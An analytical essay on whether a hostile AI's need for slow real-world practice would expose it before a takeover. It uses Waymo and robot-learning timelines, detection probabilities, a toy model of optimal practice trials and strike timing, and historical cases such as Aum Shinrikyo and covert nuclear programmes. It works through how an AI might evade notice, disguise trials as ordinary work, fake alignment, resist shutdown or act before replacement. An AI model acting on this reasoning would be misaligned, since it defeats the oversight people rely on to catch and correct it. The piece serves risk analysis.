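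By the autumn of 2026, the slow process had produced a large business. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. That was up from 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

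Waymo's own figures help to explain why the early years were so slow. Its cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which means a Waymo car has one about every 1.5 million miles. A test fleet of ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about four years to drive that far, while Waymo's present fleet does it in about three days. Developers also learn from smaller mistakes, which happen far more often. But the safer the cars become, the further they have to drive before another serious fault appears, and a company can't put thousands of cars on public roads until it has some evidence that they are safe.

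Some learning also has to start again in each place. El Español reports that when Waymo enters a new city, people first drive the cars to map the streets, and then specialists test the cars. Waymo opened its service to riders gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Wide use can still reveal new problems. In March 2026, Liberal.gr reported that federal safety agencies were investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

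The process also needed a patient investor. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

The comparison with AlphaZero is fair, but safety limits on road testing account for most of the two decades. A hostile AI that did not care about injuring strangers could put many more cars on the road at once and learn faster. But crashes would then be common, and people would probably take the cars off the road.

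### Robots that learn from their own trials

To replace human workers, an AI would need robots that could do far more than drive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how robots learn by acting in the world. In the simplest case, a robot arm tries to pick up an object, a sensor or a person checks whether it succeeded, and a learning program adjusts the software that turns camera images into movements. In 2016, researchers taught a robot to grasp this way using tens of thousands of real attempts.

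Trials like these are easy to divide among machines. If each grasp takes a minute, one robot working without a break needs about five weeks for 50,000 grasps, and ten robots need three and a half days. The robots can pool what they learn, because many learning programs can learn from experience other than their own. An improved controller can also be copied to identical machines, whereas each human apprentice has to learn the craft individually.

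Sharing between machines works less well when they differ or change. Luo and colleagues note that grippers wear, instruments drift out of calibration, and a correction that worked with one gripper may fail with its replacement. Restoring earlier software does not repair a broken object. A robot may also need a person to put the objects back after each attempt, which lengthens each cycle.

People also provide much of the teaching. A robot that has learned by imitation can drift into a position that its examples did not cover and from which it has not learned to recover. In one common method, an expert shows it what to do in the situations it gets into, often by taking over when it makes a mistake. Data that robots collect without such help often bring only modest gains, which level off and can reverse. This may be because the robot keeps practising what it already does well. Practice can also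 reinforce mistakes if the robot's success detector is wrong.

Some of this human work is disappearing. In one project that Luo and colleagues describe, AI programming agents modified a robot's training software in response to experiments on real machines. In others, robots practised in simulations that researchers had corrected with physical data. But Luo and colleagues found no physical study showing that a robot system had used its past improvements to become better at improving itself. A superintelligence might well manage this and then need fewer rounds, but it would still have to deal with broken grippers.

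### Sokolsky's thirty years

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky argues that an AI would need at least thirty years to replace human labour with robots. He bases this minimum on the history of six earlier technologies, not on how many rounds of trials the AI would need or how long each would take. Thirty years would fit about 13,000 rounds of 20 hours each, or 60 rounds of six months, and he does not argue that the AI would need either.

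| Technology | Sokolsky's count | What happened during that time |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 4 years to a working prototype, then 23 to mass production | The Wright brothers experimented for about four years. Wartime factories were building thousands of aircraft of a single model by 1918, well before Sokolsky's count ends. |
| Submarine | 63 years, from Robert Fulton's *Nautilus* (1800) to the *Hunley* (1863), which sank a warship | Fulton lost the support of the French and British governments. The *Hunley*'s builders took about two years and three boats, and their crew turned the propeller by hand, as Fulton's had. |
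| Atomic bomb | 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity | Scientists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb exploded. |
| mRNA vaccine | 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to mass production | Researchers had to stop the body from reacting badly to the mRNA and find a way to get it into cells. They also struggled for funding until demand arrived with the pandemic. |
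| LED lighting | At least 30 years | Red LEDs appeared in 1962. White light also needed a bright blue one, which researchers achieved only in the early 1990s because suitable crystals were so hard to grow. |
| Digital photography | About 30 years to beat film on cost and quality | An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975. The technology then had to wait for cheaper sensors, memory chips and computers. |

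LEDs support Sokolsky's argument best, because researchers knew what they wanted and spent decades failing to make it. The need for experiments and a lack of money both delayed mRNA. The submarine is his weakest case, because the *Hunley* used no important technology that Fulton lacked. Most of the 63 years between Fulton's submarine and the *Hunley* passed because few governments wanted to pay for submarines. That delay would not apply to an AI that badly wanted a technology, because it would not need a customer.

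The choice of dates also affects how long the trials appear to take. Between 1905 and 1938, physicists were studying other questions and did not know that fission existed, so those years were not spent on failed attempts to build an atomic bomb. If a technology depends on an undiscovered fact, an AI might face a similar wait, though it could search for the fact deliberately. The end dates in the table mostly mark mass production or commercial success, while an AI might need only one working device.

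However, counting from a later start date can make progress look faster than it was. The Wrights needed only four years partly because others had already tried and failed. They studied the records of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made many glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896. Any fair count of the practice people needed to fly should include his trials.

Sokolsky also considers some much faster projects, from a list kept by Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, and Apple went from the first iPod designs to sales in 290 days. Sokolsky sets these aside because they built on decades of earlier work, and he thinks an AI trying to build nanomachines would be in the position of the Wrights. That is reasonable for nanomachines but less so for robots, which his thirty-year prediction is about, because engineers have been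 building robots for decades.

One of his reasons for doubting robots is now out of date. In 2022 he described the most impressive ones as following pre-programmed routines on courses that people had designed. Many of the robots that Luo and colleagues review use camera images to choose their movements, and some follow spoken or written instructions. His stronger argument is that there are too few robots to run the world's supply chains, and that building more factories would take years of human labour.

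He also cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that research effort on computer chips had grown 18-fold since 1971 while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Sokolsky infers that an AI would also need ever more resources as the easy discoveries ran out. An AI could supply a lot of research effort by running more copies of itself, but it would find it harder to avoid the 14 to 24 weeks that each new batch of chips takes.

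Thirty years looks too long as a minimum for building a first working device. The Wrights, the *Hunley*'s builders and the Manhattan Project each took less than a decade of their own work, with people doing all the thinking. Thirty years is more plausible as a minimum for replacing the whole human supply chain, because the AI would have to build factories for many different products and get each one working. That figure is still a guess by analogy, and robots that could build more robots would make the process much shorter.

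### Where trials take seconds

Trials take much less time in software. A program can run a test, restore the previous state and try again, and thousands of copies can do this at once. Even run one after another, a thousand ten-second trials take less than three hours. Luo and colleagues point out that programs which improve their own code can judge each new version with automatic tests, whereas a robot's trials take time, cause wear and require a reset. An AI that wanted to get better at finding flaws in widely used software could practise on its own copy, without touching anyone else's.

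Trials still take time when the answer depends on something outside the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals when patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. Running the same tests faster would not have revealed this mistake.

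Trials that involve conversation can also be slow. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved strangely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long. An AI can rehearse a conversation with a simulated person in seconds, but to learn how a real official will respond, it has to contact one and wait for a reply. Training a large new AI model can take weeks or months, so even an AI that only wanted to improve itself would sometimes have to wait.

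Organisations can be slower than any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the productivity gains from electrifying factories were hard to see for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners first had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked, and they learned how by experimenting. An AI that needed people to reorganise an industry would face similar delays, though it could avoid some of them by starting with new factories.

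The time an AI needs for practice therefore depends heavily on its plan, and could range from hours to decades. An AI could learn to break into computers very quickly, but learning to make new hardware could take years if every change required another batch of chips. Some of the times below cover a single trial, and others cover a whole process.

| Activity | Time | What the time covers | Main cause of the delay | Source |
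|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing dyes with a robot | About 4.5 minutes | One mixture | Speed of the robot | Qin and colleagues |
| Playing chess in software | A few hours | All of AlphaZero's training | Computing power | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Making protein without cells | 20 to 30 hours | One reaction | Chemistry, and queues for the machines | Smith and colleagues |
| Making protein without cells | About 3 to 6 weeks | One round, on average | Equipment and human work | Calculated from Smith and colleagues |
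| Producing a new mRNA vaccine | 45 days | Genetic sequence to first batch, without testing in people | Design and manufacturing | *Contra EY* |
| Making computer chips | 14 to 24 weeks | Raw materials to finished product | Manufacturing equipment | A commenter quoted in *Contra EY* |
| Building a new aircraft of a familiar kind | 143 days | Design and construction of the P-80 | Engineering work | *Contra EY* |
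| Learning from other research groups | 1 to 2 years | One exchange of findings through papers | Publishing habits | Sequoia Capital |
| Developing self-driving cars | More than 20 years | The whole process | Limits on risk to the public | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Adapting factories to electricity | Nearly 40 years | First central power station to clear productivity gains | Redesigning buildings and work | Narayanan and Kapoor |

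## How likely the trials are to be noticed, and whether an AI would risk them

The longer an AI has to practise, the more chances people have to notice what it is doing. Suppose that people notice each trial with probability p, and that noticing one trial has no effect on whether they notice another. They miss a single trial with probability 1 − p, and they miss all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they notice at least one is therefore

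1 − (1 − p)^n

If each trial independently has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is about 10% after ten trials, 63% after 100, and above 99.99% after 1,000. On these assumptions, an AI that needed many hundreds of trials would almost certainly be detected.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the same calculation for an AI that people might shut down. If the risk of shutdown is p in each period, the probability that the AI is still running after t periods is (1 − p)^t.

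Nobody has measured p for a hostile AI, and 1% is only an example. Even a good estimate of the average would not be enough, because the formula assumes independent trials, and real trials are often not independent.

### Trials that people see together or not at all

Suppose that half of all programmes take place where nobody would ever notice them, and that each trial in the other half has a 2% chance of being noticed. The average chance per trial is still 1%. After 100 trials each, people would have noticed 87% of the visible programmes and none of the others. That is 43% overall, compared with 63% if every trial had a 1% chance. The overall figure cannot exceed 50%, however long the programmes run.

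The average misleads because noticing the same programme a second or third time adds little and does not expose the programmes that nobody sees. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever some programmes are easier to notice than others. In this example, extra vigilance helps more when it reaches the invisible programmes. Doubling p in the visible half, from 2% to 4%, raises the chance of being noticed after 100 trials from 43% to 49%, while bringing half of the invisible programmes up to the original 2% raises it to 65%.

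Trials within one programme can also be noticed together. If an AI runs 100 trials in ten rounds, and people notice either a whole round or none of it, they have ten chances to notice instead of 100. With a 1% chance per round, they would notice at least one round only about 10% of the time. GPT-5 tested some 36,000 recipes for making protein, but it did so in six rounds at a single laboratory, so an outsider would have had far fewer than 36,000 separate chances to see the work.

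Correlation can also hurt the AI, because one suspicious failure may lead people to recheck the records and find others they had overlooked.

### Seeing a failure and recognising it

People who see a failure may not understand what it means, so p is the probability that they see a trial multiplied by the probability that they then recognise its significance. If people see one trial in five and recognise one in twenty of those they see, p is 1%. Even if they saw every failure, they could still have almost no chance of recognising a hostile programme.

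*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines what would make an event a successful warning shot, meaning a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that shows people the danger before a catastrophe. Its conditions include that people see the harm and attribute it to AI, and that the event is sudden and surprising enough to change their minds, since people tend to get used to gradual change. People can see a harm without being able to establish its cause, as has happened with pandemics. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, but its origin is still unresolved, as is the place where the 1918 influenza began.

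Even people looking for signs of danger may not agree on what would count as one. In the comments under *Contra EY*, one reader doubted that humanity would survive more than a year after the release of a capable AGI, and others discussed a bet. One of them asked what unambiguous sign would come early enough to be useful, and another couldn't name one. The best suggestion was an AI secretly using a major computing centre for some days before anyone found out, but the reader who offered it thought even this would not show that a takeover was a year away.

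Hostile failures are even harder to recognize when they are rare. If a hostile AI caused 100 of a million failures in laboratories, factories and computer systems, a check that flagged 90% of the hostile failures and only 1% of the rest would flag 90 hostile failures and 9,999 ordinary ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged failures would be hostile. An investigator who worked through 100 flagged cases would expect to find about one hostile failure, and might well stop taking the flags seriously before finishing.

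If a second check of the same quality made mistakes independently of the first, running it on the flagged failures would help a great deal, leaving 81 hostile cases and about 100 ordinary ones. But an ordinary failure unusual enough to be flagged by one check will often be flagged by the other, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Investigators would do much better if they could tell which failures came from the same source. A laboratory with 100 ordinary failures would produce about one flag and one with 100 hostile failures about 90, so investigators could easily tell them apart. This works only if the hostile failures are concentrated. A laboratory with 10,000 failures, one of them hostile, would produce about 101 flags, compared with about 100 if none were hostile.

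*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warning shots are unlikely to be clear. The base-rate example supports this for single failures that resemble accidents. It has little bearing on events so unusual that ordinary failures never produce them, because even one would stand out.

### Practice through ordinary work

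An AI may not need to practise in secret. Companies want AI systems to run experiments, operate machinery and control robots, and a system that does this work gains practical knowledge with its employer's approval. The employer sees the failures, records them, pays for repairs and asks the AI to try again. The employer can learn from this work what the AI is able to do, but not what it intends, because a bad batch of protein looks the same whether the AI plans only to make medicines or eventually to use the skill against people. This is probably the strongest objection to the claim that learning by doing would expose a hostile AI.

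Slow trials can fail to warn people even when they are visible, as in Sokolsky's own forecast in *Contra EY*, where an AGI takes over supply chains with human permission. After a few years of peaceful coexistence, he expects people to mock the researchers who warned about AGI and to accept its experiments as necessary for raising living standards. The trials in this forecast are as slow as his argument requires, but people watch the AI learn for thirty years and are pleased with its progress.

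*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar route to a permanent loss of human influence, in which institutions gradually delegate important decisions to AI and come to depend on it, without any single disaster. The paper adds that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Those protections do not require anyone to detect a hostile trial.

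Ordinary work would not teach an AI everything, however, just as Lockheed's experience with one version of the TriStar only partly carried over to the next. Suppose a takeover plan needs 100 trials and ordinary work can supply 70 of them. With p at 1%, the chance that people notice at least one of the remaining 30 is 26%, compared with 63% for all 100. If ordinary work supplies 90, the chance falls to 10%. But the remaining trials would be the ones with no legitimate purpose, so people might be more likely to notice each of them. At 5% per trial, the chance that they notice at least one of the last ten would be 40%.

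An employer who has watched an AI master a dangerous process can restrict its access to the equipment even without knowing its aims, which are much harder to learn. Saklakov proves that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know each other's incentives, no stable peace is possible, because either people would shut the AI down first or it would strike first. But people do not learn an AI's incentives from its ordinary work, and Saklakov notes that it would be hard to measure whether its incentive was slightly positive or slightly negative.

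A long record of good behaviour might not show that an AI is harmless either. Suppose people initially think there is a 5% chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would behave exactly like a harmless one until it was ready, ten years of excellent work should leave the estimate at 5%. If half of all hostile AIs would have revealed their hostility in that time, the estimate should fall to about 2.6%. The reassurance people can take from those ten years therefore depends on how patient hostile AIs would be.

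### A toy model of practising, waiting and acting early

The following toy model uses invented numbers to show how the risk of discovery might affect an AI's decision. The AI first carries out n practice trials and then makes one attempt at takeover. Its chance of failing in that attempt is

0.95 / √(n + 1)

so without practice it succeeds only 5% of the time, and after three trials it succeeds 52.5% of the time. Cutting the chance of failure in half always takes about four times as many trials, as on a learning curve with an α of 0.5. People notice each practice trial with probability p and stop the AI for good if they do. The chance that the AI gets through its practice and then succeeds is

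(1 − p)^n × (1 − 0.95 / √(n + 1))

Another trial makes the final attempt more likely to succeed, but it might be noticed and end the project. The improvement is large enough to justify this risk at first, but eventually becomes too small. The table gives the number of trials that maximises the AI's overall chance of success, and the outcomes if it runs that many.

| Chance of noticing each trial (p) | Best number of practice trials | People stop it during practice | Its attempt fails | Its attempt succeeds |
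|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65 | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| 2% | 9 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 10% | 3 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| 30% | 1 | 30% | 47% | 23% |

Better detection protects people mainly by leaving the AI less prepared. When p, the chance that people notice a given trial, rises from 2% to 10%, the chance of catching the AI during practice rises only from 17% to 27%, because the AI runs three trials instead of nine. But if it goes on to make an attempt, it fails 48% of the time instead of 30%. Better detection also raises the chance that people see a failed trial or a failed attempt, from 17% at p = 0.1% to 77% at p = 30%.

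If the chance of being noticed is correlated across trials, the better choice can switch from stopping early to carrying on. Suppose that half of all programmes are invisible, that people notice each trial in the other half with a probability of 20%, and that the AI does not know which kind of programme it has. The average probability is 10%, as in the third row of the table, but the AI now has a 40% chance of success if it stops after three trials and a 45% chance if it carries on to 100. By carrying on, the AI is in effect betting that its programme is invisible, which becomes more likely with each trial that goes unnoticed.

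The shape of the failure formula is arbitrary. In the model, any detection ends the project, although in practice people may recognise a threat and fail to stop it.

### Whether the attempt is worth making

Besides choosing how much to practise, the AI could decide not to attempt a takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that disempowering humanity would have drawbacks as well as benefits for an AI, and that we should not expect it to try if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

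In Saklakov's numerical example, an AI earns a reward r in each period, values a reward one period later at 99% of one now, and runs a 1% risk per period that people will shut it down. Continuing to obey is worth about 50r to it. Taking control removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99r, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. Takeover is therefore the better choice unless those losses exceed about 49r. Since nothing in the model changes over time except that the AI might be shut down, an AI that is going to take control does best to do so immediately.

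This conclusion depends on Saklakov's assumption that an attempted takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that the only loss is being shut down if it fails. The attempt is then worth 99r × s, which is more than 50r only if s is above 51%. An unpractised AI from the toy model, with its 5% chance of success, would do better to obey. If each trial carried a 2% chance of discovery, practising nine times and then attempting a takeover would succeed 58% of the time, which is just enough to be worthwhile if we ignore the time spent practising. At 10% per trial, the AI's best plan would succeed only 38% of the time, so it would not practise or attempt a takeover.

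People would then see no failed attempts, which could mean either that no AI was hostile or that hostile AIs existed but were not yet willing to take the risk.

### Replacement and rivals

Waiting is risky for an AI that its developers may replace, and the risk is greatest when its plan needs slow physical trials. Suppose each practice trial takes a month and has a 2% chance of being noticed. With no risk of replacement, the AI's best plan is to run nine trials, which gives it a 58% chance of success. If there is a 5% chance each month that developers replace it, or about 46% over a year, its best plan is to run only four trials, and its chance of success falls to 43%. If each trial takes only a day, the AI can run nine trials under the same monthly risk of replacement and still have a 57% chance of success.

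Obedience also becomes less attractive as the risk of being shut down or replaced rises. If that risk goes from 1% to 6% per period in Saklakov's example, the value of obeying falls from about 50r to 14r, and the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile falls from 51% to 15%. An AI that was certain to be replaced tomorrow, and cared only about avoiding that, would lose nothing by trying even with a 5% chance of success.

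*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early takeover attempts are more plausible than people once thought. Developers now retrain and replace their models often, so a model might expect to lose its present values before it could take over, and make a clumsy or partial attempt while it still had them. It would have less reason to hurry if it didn't care what happened after its replacement, or if it expected its successor to want the same things.

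A rival AI creates the same pressure, since it may take control first if an AI waits. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading company is only a month ahead of two competitors. When the company decides to shut down its most capable model, which is misaligned, the model resists. The scenario is a forecast, not evidence, but in a race that close, an AI whose trials took a month each could run only about one before its rivals caught up.

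*Making deals with early schemers* suggests an alternative for AIs that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Such an AI may have no good options, so people could offer it something in return for cooperating. In the toy model's terms, an AI with a 5% chance of success and no future otherwise should accept any offer worth more than a twentieth of what it would gain from a takeover, as long as it believes people will keep their promise.

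### Whether a hostile AI would be patient

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect a misaligned AI to be patient. Developers can shut down and update a model that behaves badly. A smarter misaligned AI could work this out and pretend to be aligned, during training and afterwards, to gain power later. By the time people discovered the deception, the AI might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

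*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that few AIs would be both strong enough to do frightening damage and too weak to take over. An AI in that narrow range would probably realise this and wait.

An AI could be patient much more easily if it could practise through ordinary work. In the toy model, an AI with no risk of discovery or replacement would need 360 trials to reach a 95% chance of success and 9,024 to reach 99%. At one trial a day, those would take about one year and 25 years. So even a patient AI might settle for less than certainty, particularly if its trials were slow.

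An AI that waits until it thinks it has a 95% chance of success can still fail badly if it has misjudged that chance, and current systems often misjudge theirs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether they had succeeded at tasks they had just finished. One of them, Google's Gemini, predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. An AI that was equally overconfident about a takeover would easily clear the 51% threshold and fail about four times in five.

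In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could judge their chances of success before starting a task. They first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, except among Anthropic's Claude models, whose overconfidence fell as their abilities rose.

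In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that knew its own abilities perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

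Some models learned from this and others did not. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly nothing. All the models chose sensibly given what they believed about their chances, but their beliefs were too optimistic. A weak AI might therefore attempt a takeover because it overestimates its chance of success, even if it reasons consistently from that estimate.

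Longer tasks did not reliably correct the models' overconfidence. In a third experiment, models worked through software problems that took many steps and estimated their chance of success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident.

These results count against the idea that an AI in the dangerous middle range would realise it was there. But they come from programming tasks, and in the first two experiments Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' ability to reason before answering. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and they warn that self-assessment could improve quickly. An AI could also learn how far to trust its estimates of its own abilities from thousands of harmless failures in ordinary work, before it risked anything.

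The number of AIs matters as well as their average judgement. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* mentions the argument that people should expect many warnings because of the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors decide separately and the most overoptimistic one acts even if all the others hold back. If 100 hostile AIs each had an independent 1% chance of misjudging their position badly enough to make a premature attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. If all 100 were copies of the same model in similar circumstances, probably either all of them or none of them would make the mistake, and the chance could be as low as 1%.

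## What outsiders noticed and did when weapons programmes learned by failing

Nobody has yet caught an AI rehearsing a takeover, but human groups have often practised with weapons while others had good reason to stop them. Their history is a rough test of the critics' last two premises, that people notice failures and recognise their causes, and that they then act in time.

### A cult that kept failing

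On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring about 5,500. The cult had been trying to kill large numbers of people for five years, and most of its attempts had failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the history of the cult's weapons programmes, partly from interviews with members. Bleek reviews their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

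In early 1990, members made their first attempts, driving trucks around the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases while spraying a liquid they hoped was a deadly poison. It apparently made nobody ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities noticed nothing. These failures were much harder to detect than a success would have been because they left no victims to investigate.

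People did notice the next big failure. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes how the cult tried to start an anthrax epidemic from the roof of its eight-storey headquarters. Five residents complained of a foul smell on 29 June 1993, followed by 41 complaints the next day and 118 the day after, when neighbours also saw mist coming from the roof. Officials traced the smell to the building and asked to go inside, but members refused. The officials took air samples and photographs, found no obvious danger to health, and refrigerated some of the fluid that had collected on the wall. On 2 July angry residents got the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, to agree to stop using the device and leave the building. Two weeks later officials inspected it and found black stains on the walls but no equipment.

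The neighbours had ended the trial because it smelled, but the programme continued. Nobody tested the stored fluid for dangerous microbes until after November 1999, when researchers found anthrax bacteria in it. In 1999, Takahashi and colleagues surveyed doctors at 39 local clinics and hospitals, none of whom had seen a case of anthrax among the residents most at risk.

Officials knew the cult was responsible for the Kameido release but not what it was doing. A year later, the cult's sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed seven people and injured hundreds. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the cult wanted to stop three judges from ruling against it in a land dispute and to find out whether it could spread sarin on a large scale. Investigators identified the poison but at first suspected a former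 chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home. People thought he had released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller, although nothing in his house could have produced it.

Twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a strange smell spread across farmland near the cult's main compound. The police came, but when the cult refused to let them in, they dropped the matter. Frightened, the cult destroyed the truck it had used at Matsumoto. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports speculation that losing the truck, the cult's only tested delivery system, affected how the cult later attacked Tokyo.

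Some outsiders worked out the truth or came close. Lawyers campaigning against the cult told the police in April 1994, two months before Matsumoto, that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. In November a soil sample from near the compound contained a chemical that suggested the presence of sarin. In January 1995 an American analyst, Kyle Olson, judged that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal and that the next target would be the Tokyo subway.

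By then the police were preparing to act, but regional forces shared information poorly, and an earthquake in Kobe that January delayed them further. Aum's leaders then learned that the police were about to search their buildings in connection with a kidnapping. According to evidence described by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Aum attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation and gain time.

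Here the prospect of a raid set off the attack, whereas the critics assume that action by people reduces the danger. That prospect may also have made the attack less deadly, since the cult made mistakes in preparing that batch of sarin and used a poor method to spread it. In the toy model of an AI practising in secret, better detection likewise led to earlier and less competent attempts.

Within days of the attack, 2,500 officers descended on the cult's compounds, and by early May more than 300 members were in custody, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The police arrested many of them on minor charges such as riding stolen bicycles, running red lights and, at least once, failing to return a library book. They could presumably have used such charges earlier, so a lack of legal power does not fully explain why they had done so little. Despite the arrests, cult members left chemical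 devices in station toilets in May, and someone did the same in July, though none of the devices killed anyone.

Careless policing still slowed the cult down. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in buying land, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. The cult took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. People can therefore delay a hostile project they haven't recognised, if those running it overestimate what people know. An AI that could read police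 emails would be harder to delay in this way.

### A flash over New Mexico

Aum's failures were often small or puzzling, but people can also misunderstand a trial they see from hundreds of miles away. The Manhattan Project tested its implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. An Associated Press story, Trinity Remembered's *Munitions Explode at Alamo Dump*, mentions reports of the flash and blast from as far away as Gallup, 235 miles to the northwest. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Trinity* describes a navy pilot near Albuquerque who asked air traffic control what had lit up his cockpit and was told only, "Don't fly south."

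The army said that a remote ammunition store had exploded without hurting anyone. Its announcement, reproduced in Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement*, added that the army might have to move a few civilians out of their homes temporarily because the weather could affect the contents of gas shells. That would have explained an evacuation if radioactive fallout had made one necessary.

The army had prepared the announcement in advance. *The Blind Saw the Light* (Groves, 2015) reprints a memo that Groves, the project's commander, sent to the secretary of war two days after the test. Groves wrote that news stories began to reach the Associated Press in Albuquerque from all over the state, so he had the nearby air base issue the announcement. With help from the Office of Censorship, he limited coverage to that announcement and short eyewitness accounts.

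Michael Ann Sullivan writes on the New Mexico History website that the outsiders who saw the explosion did not guess its significance. They had only three weeks to guess it before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. On 31 August the El Paso Herald-Post admitted that the army had fooled it. The newspaper called the test "the story of the half-century", according to Business Insider.

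The false explanation worked partly because an ammunition explosion was plausible and most people didn't know an atomic bomb was possible. The government also controlled the news. A hostile AI would not have a censorship office, but it might not need one. If its secret experiment started a laboratory fire, the company that owned the laboratory might tell reporters in good faith that faulty wiring was to blame.

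Soviet intelligence already knew about the bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others inside the project, who had told Moscow far more than anyone could have learned from seeing the flash.

### Discovering secret nuclear programmes

Governments that later tried to build bombs in secret had to hide their work for years. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* examines programmes in which American officials knew that a state wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but did not know how well its research was going. Each state hid its programme with a coordinated deception that lasted years and involved thousands of people.

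The table gives approximate delays for six secret projects. Some began as part of longer programmes, and the discovery dates mark when foreign governments or the public identified the project, not when they first became suspicious.

| Project | Start | Discovery | Delay | How outsiders found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | 1958 | 1960 | About 2 years | Photographs and reports from visitors | American inspections; Israel had a bomb by about 1967 |
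| South Africa's nuclear explosives | 1974 | 1977 | About 3 years | Satellite pictures of a test site | Foreign pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years | Inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War | Inspectors had the programme dismantled |
| Iran's uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | About 17 years | An exiled opposition group revealed a site at Natanz | Inspections, sanctions, negotiations and sabotage, then air strikes in 2025 |
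| Libya's uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | About 8 years | Intelligence about its foreign suppliers | Libya gave up the programme |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs that Israel obtained | Israel bombed the reactor within months |

The delay before outsiders notice a programme can vary greatly depending on when the count starts. Iran began its enrichment work in 1985, but it had been building at Natanz for only a year or two when an opposition group exposed the site. By then, American officials had suspected for years that Iran wanted a bomb.

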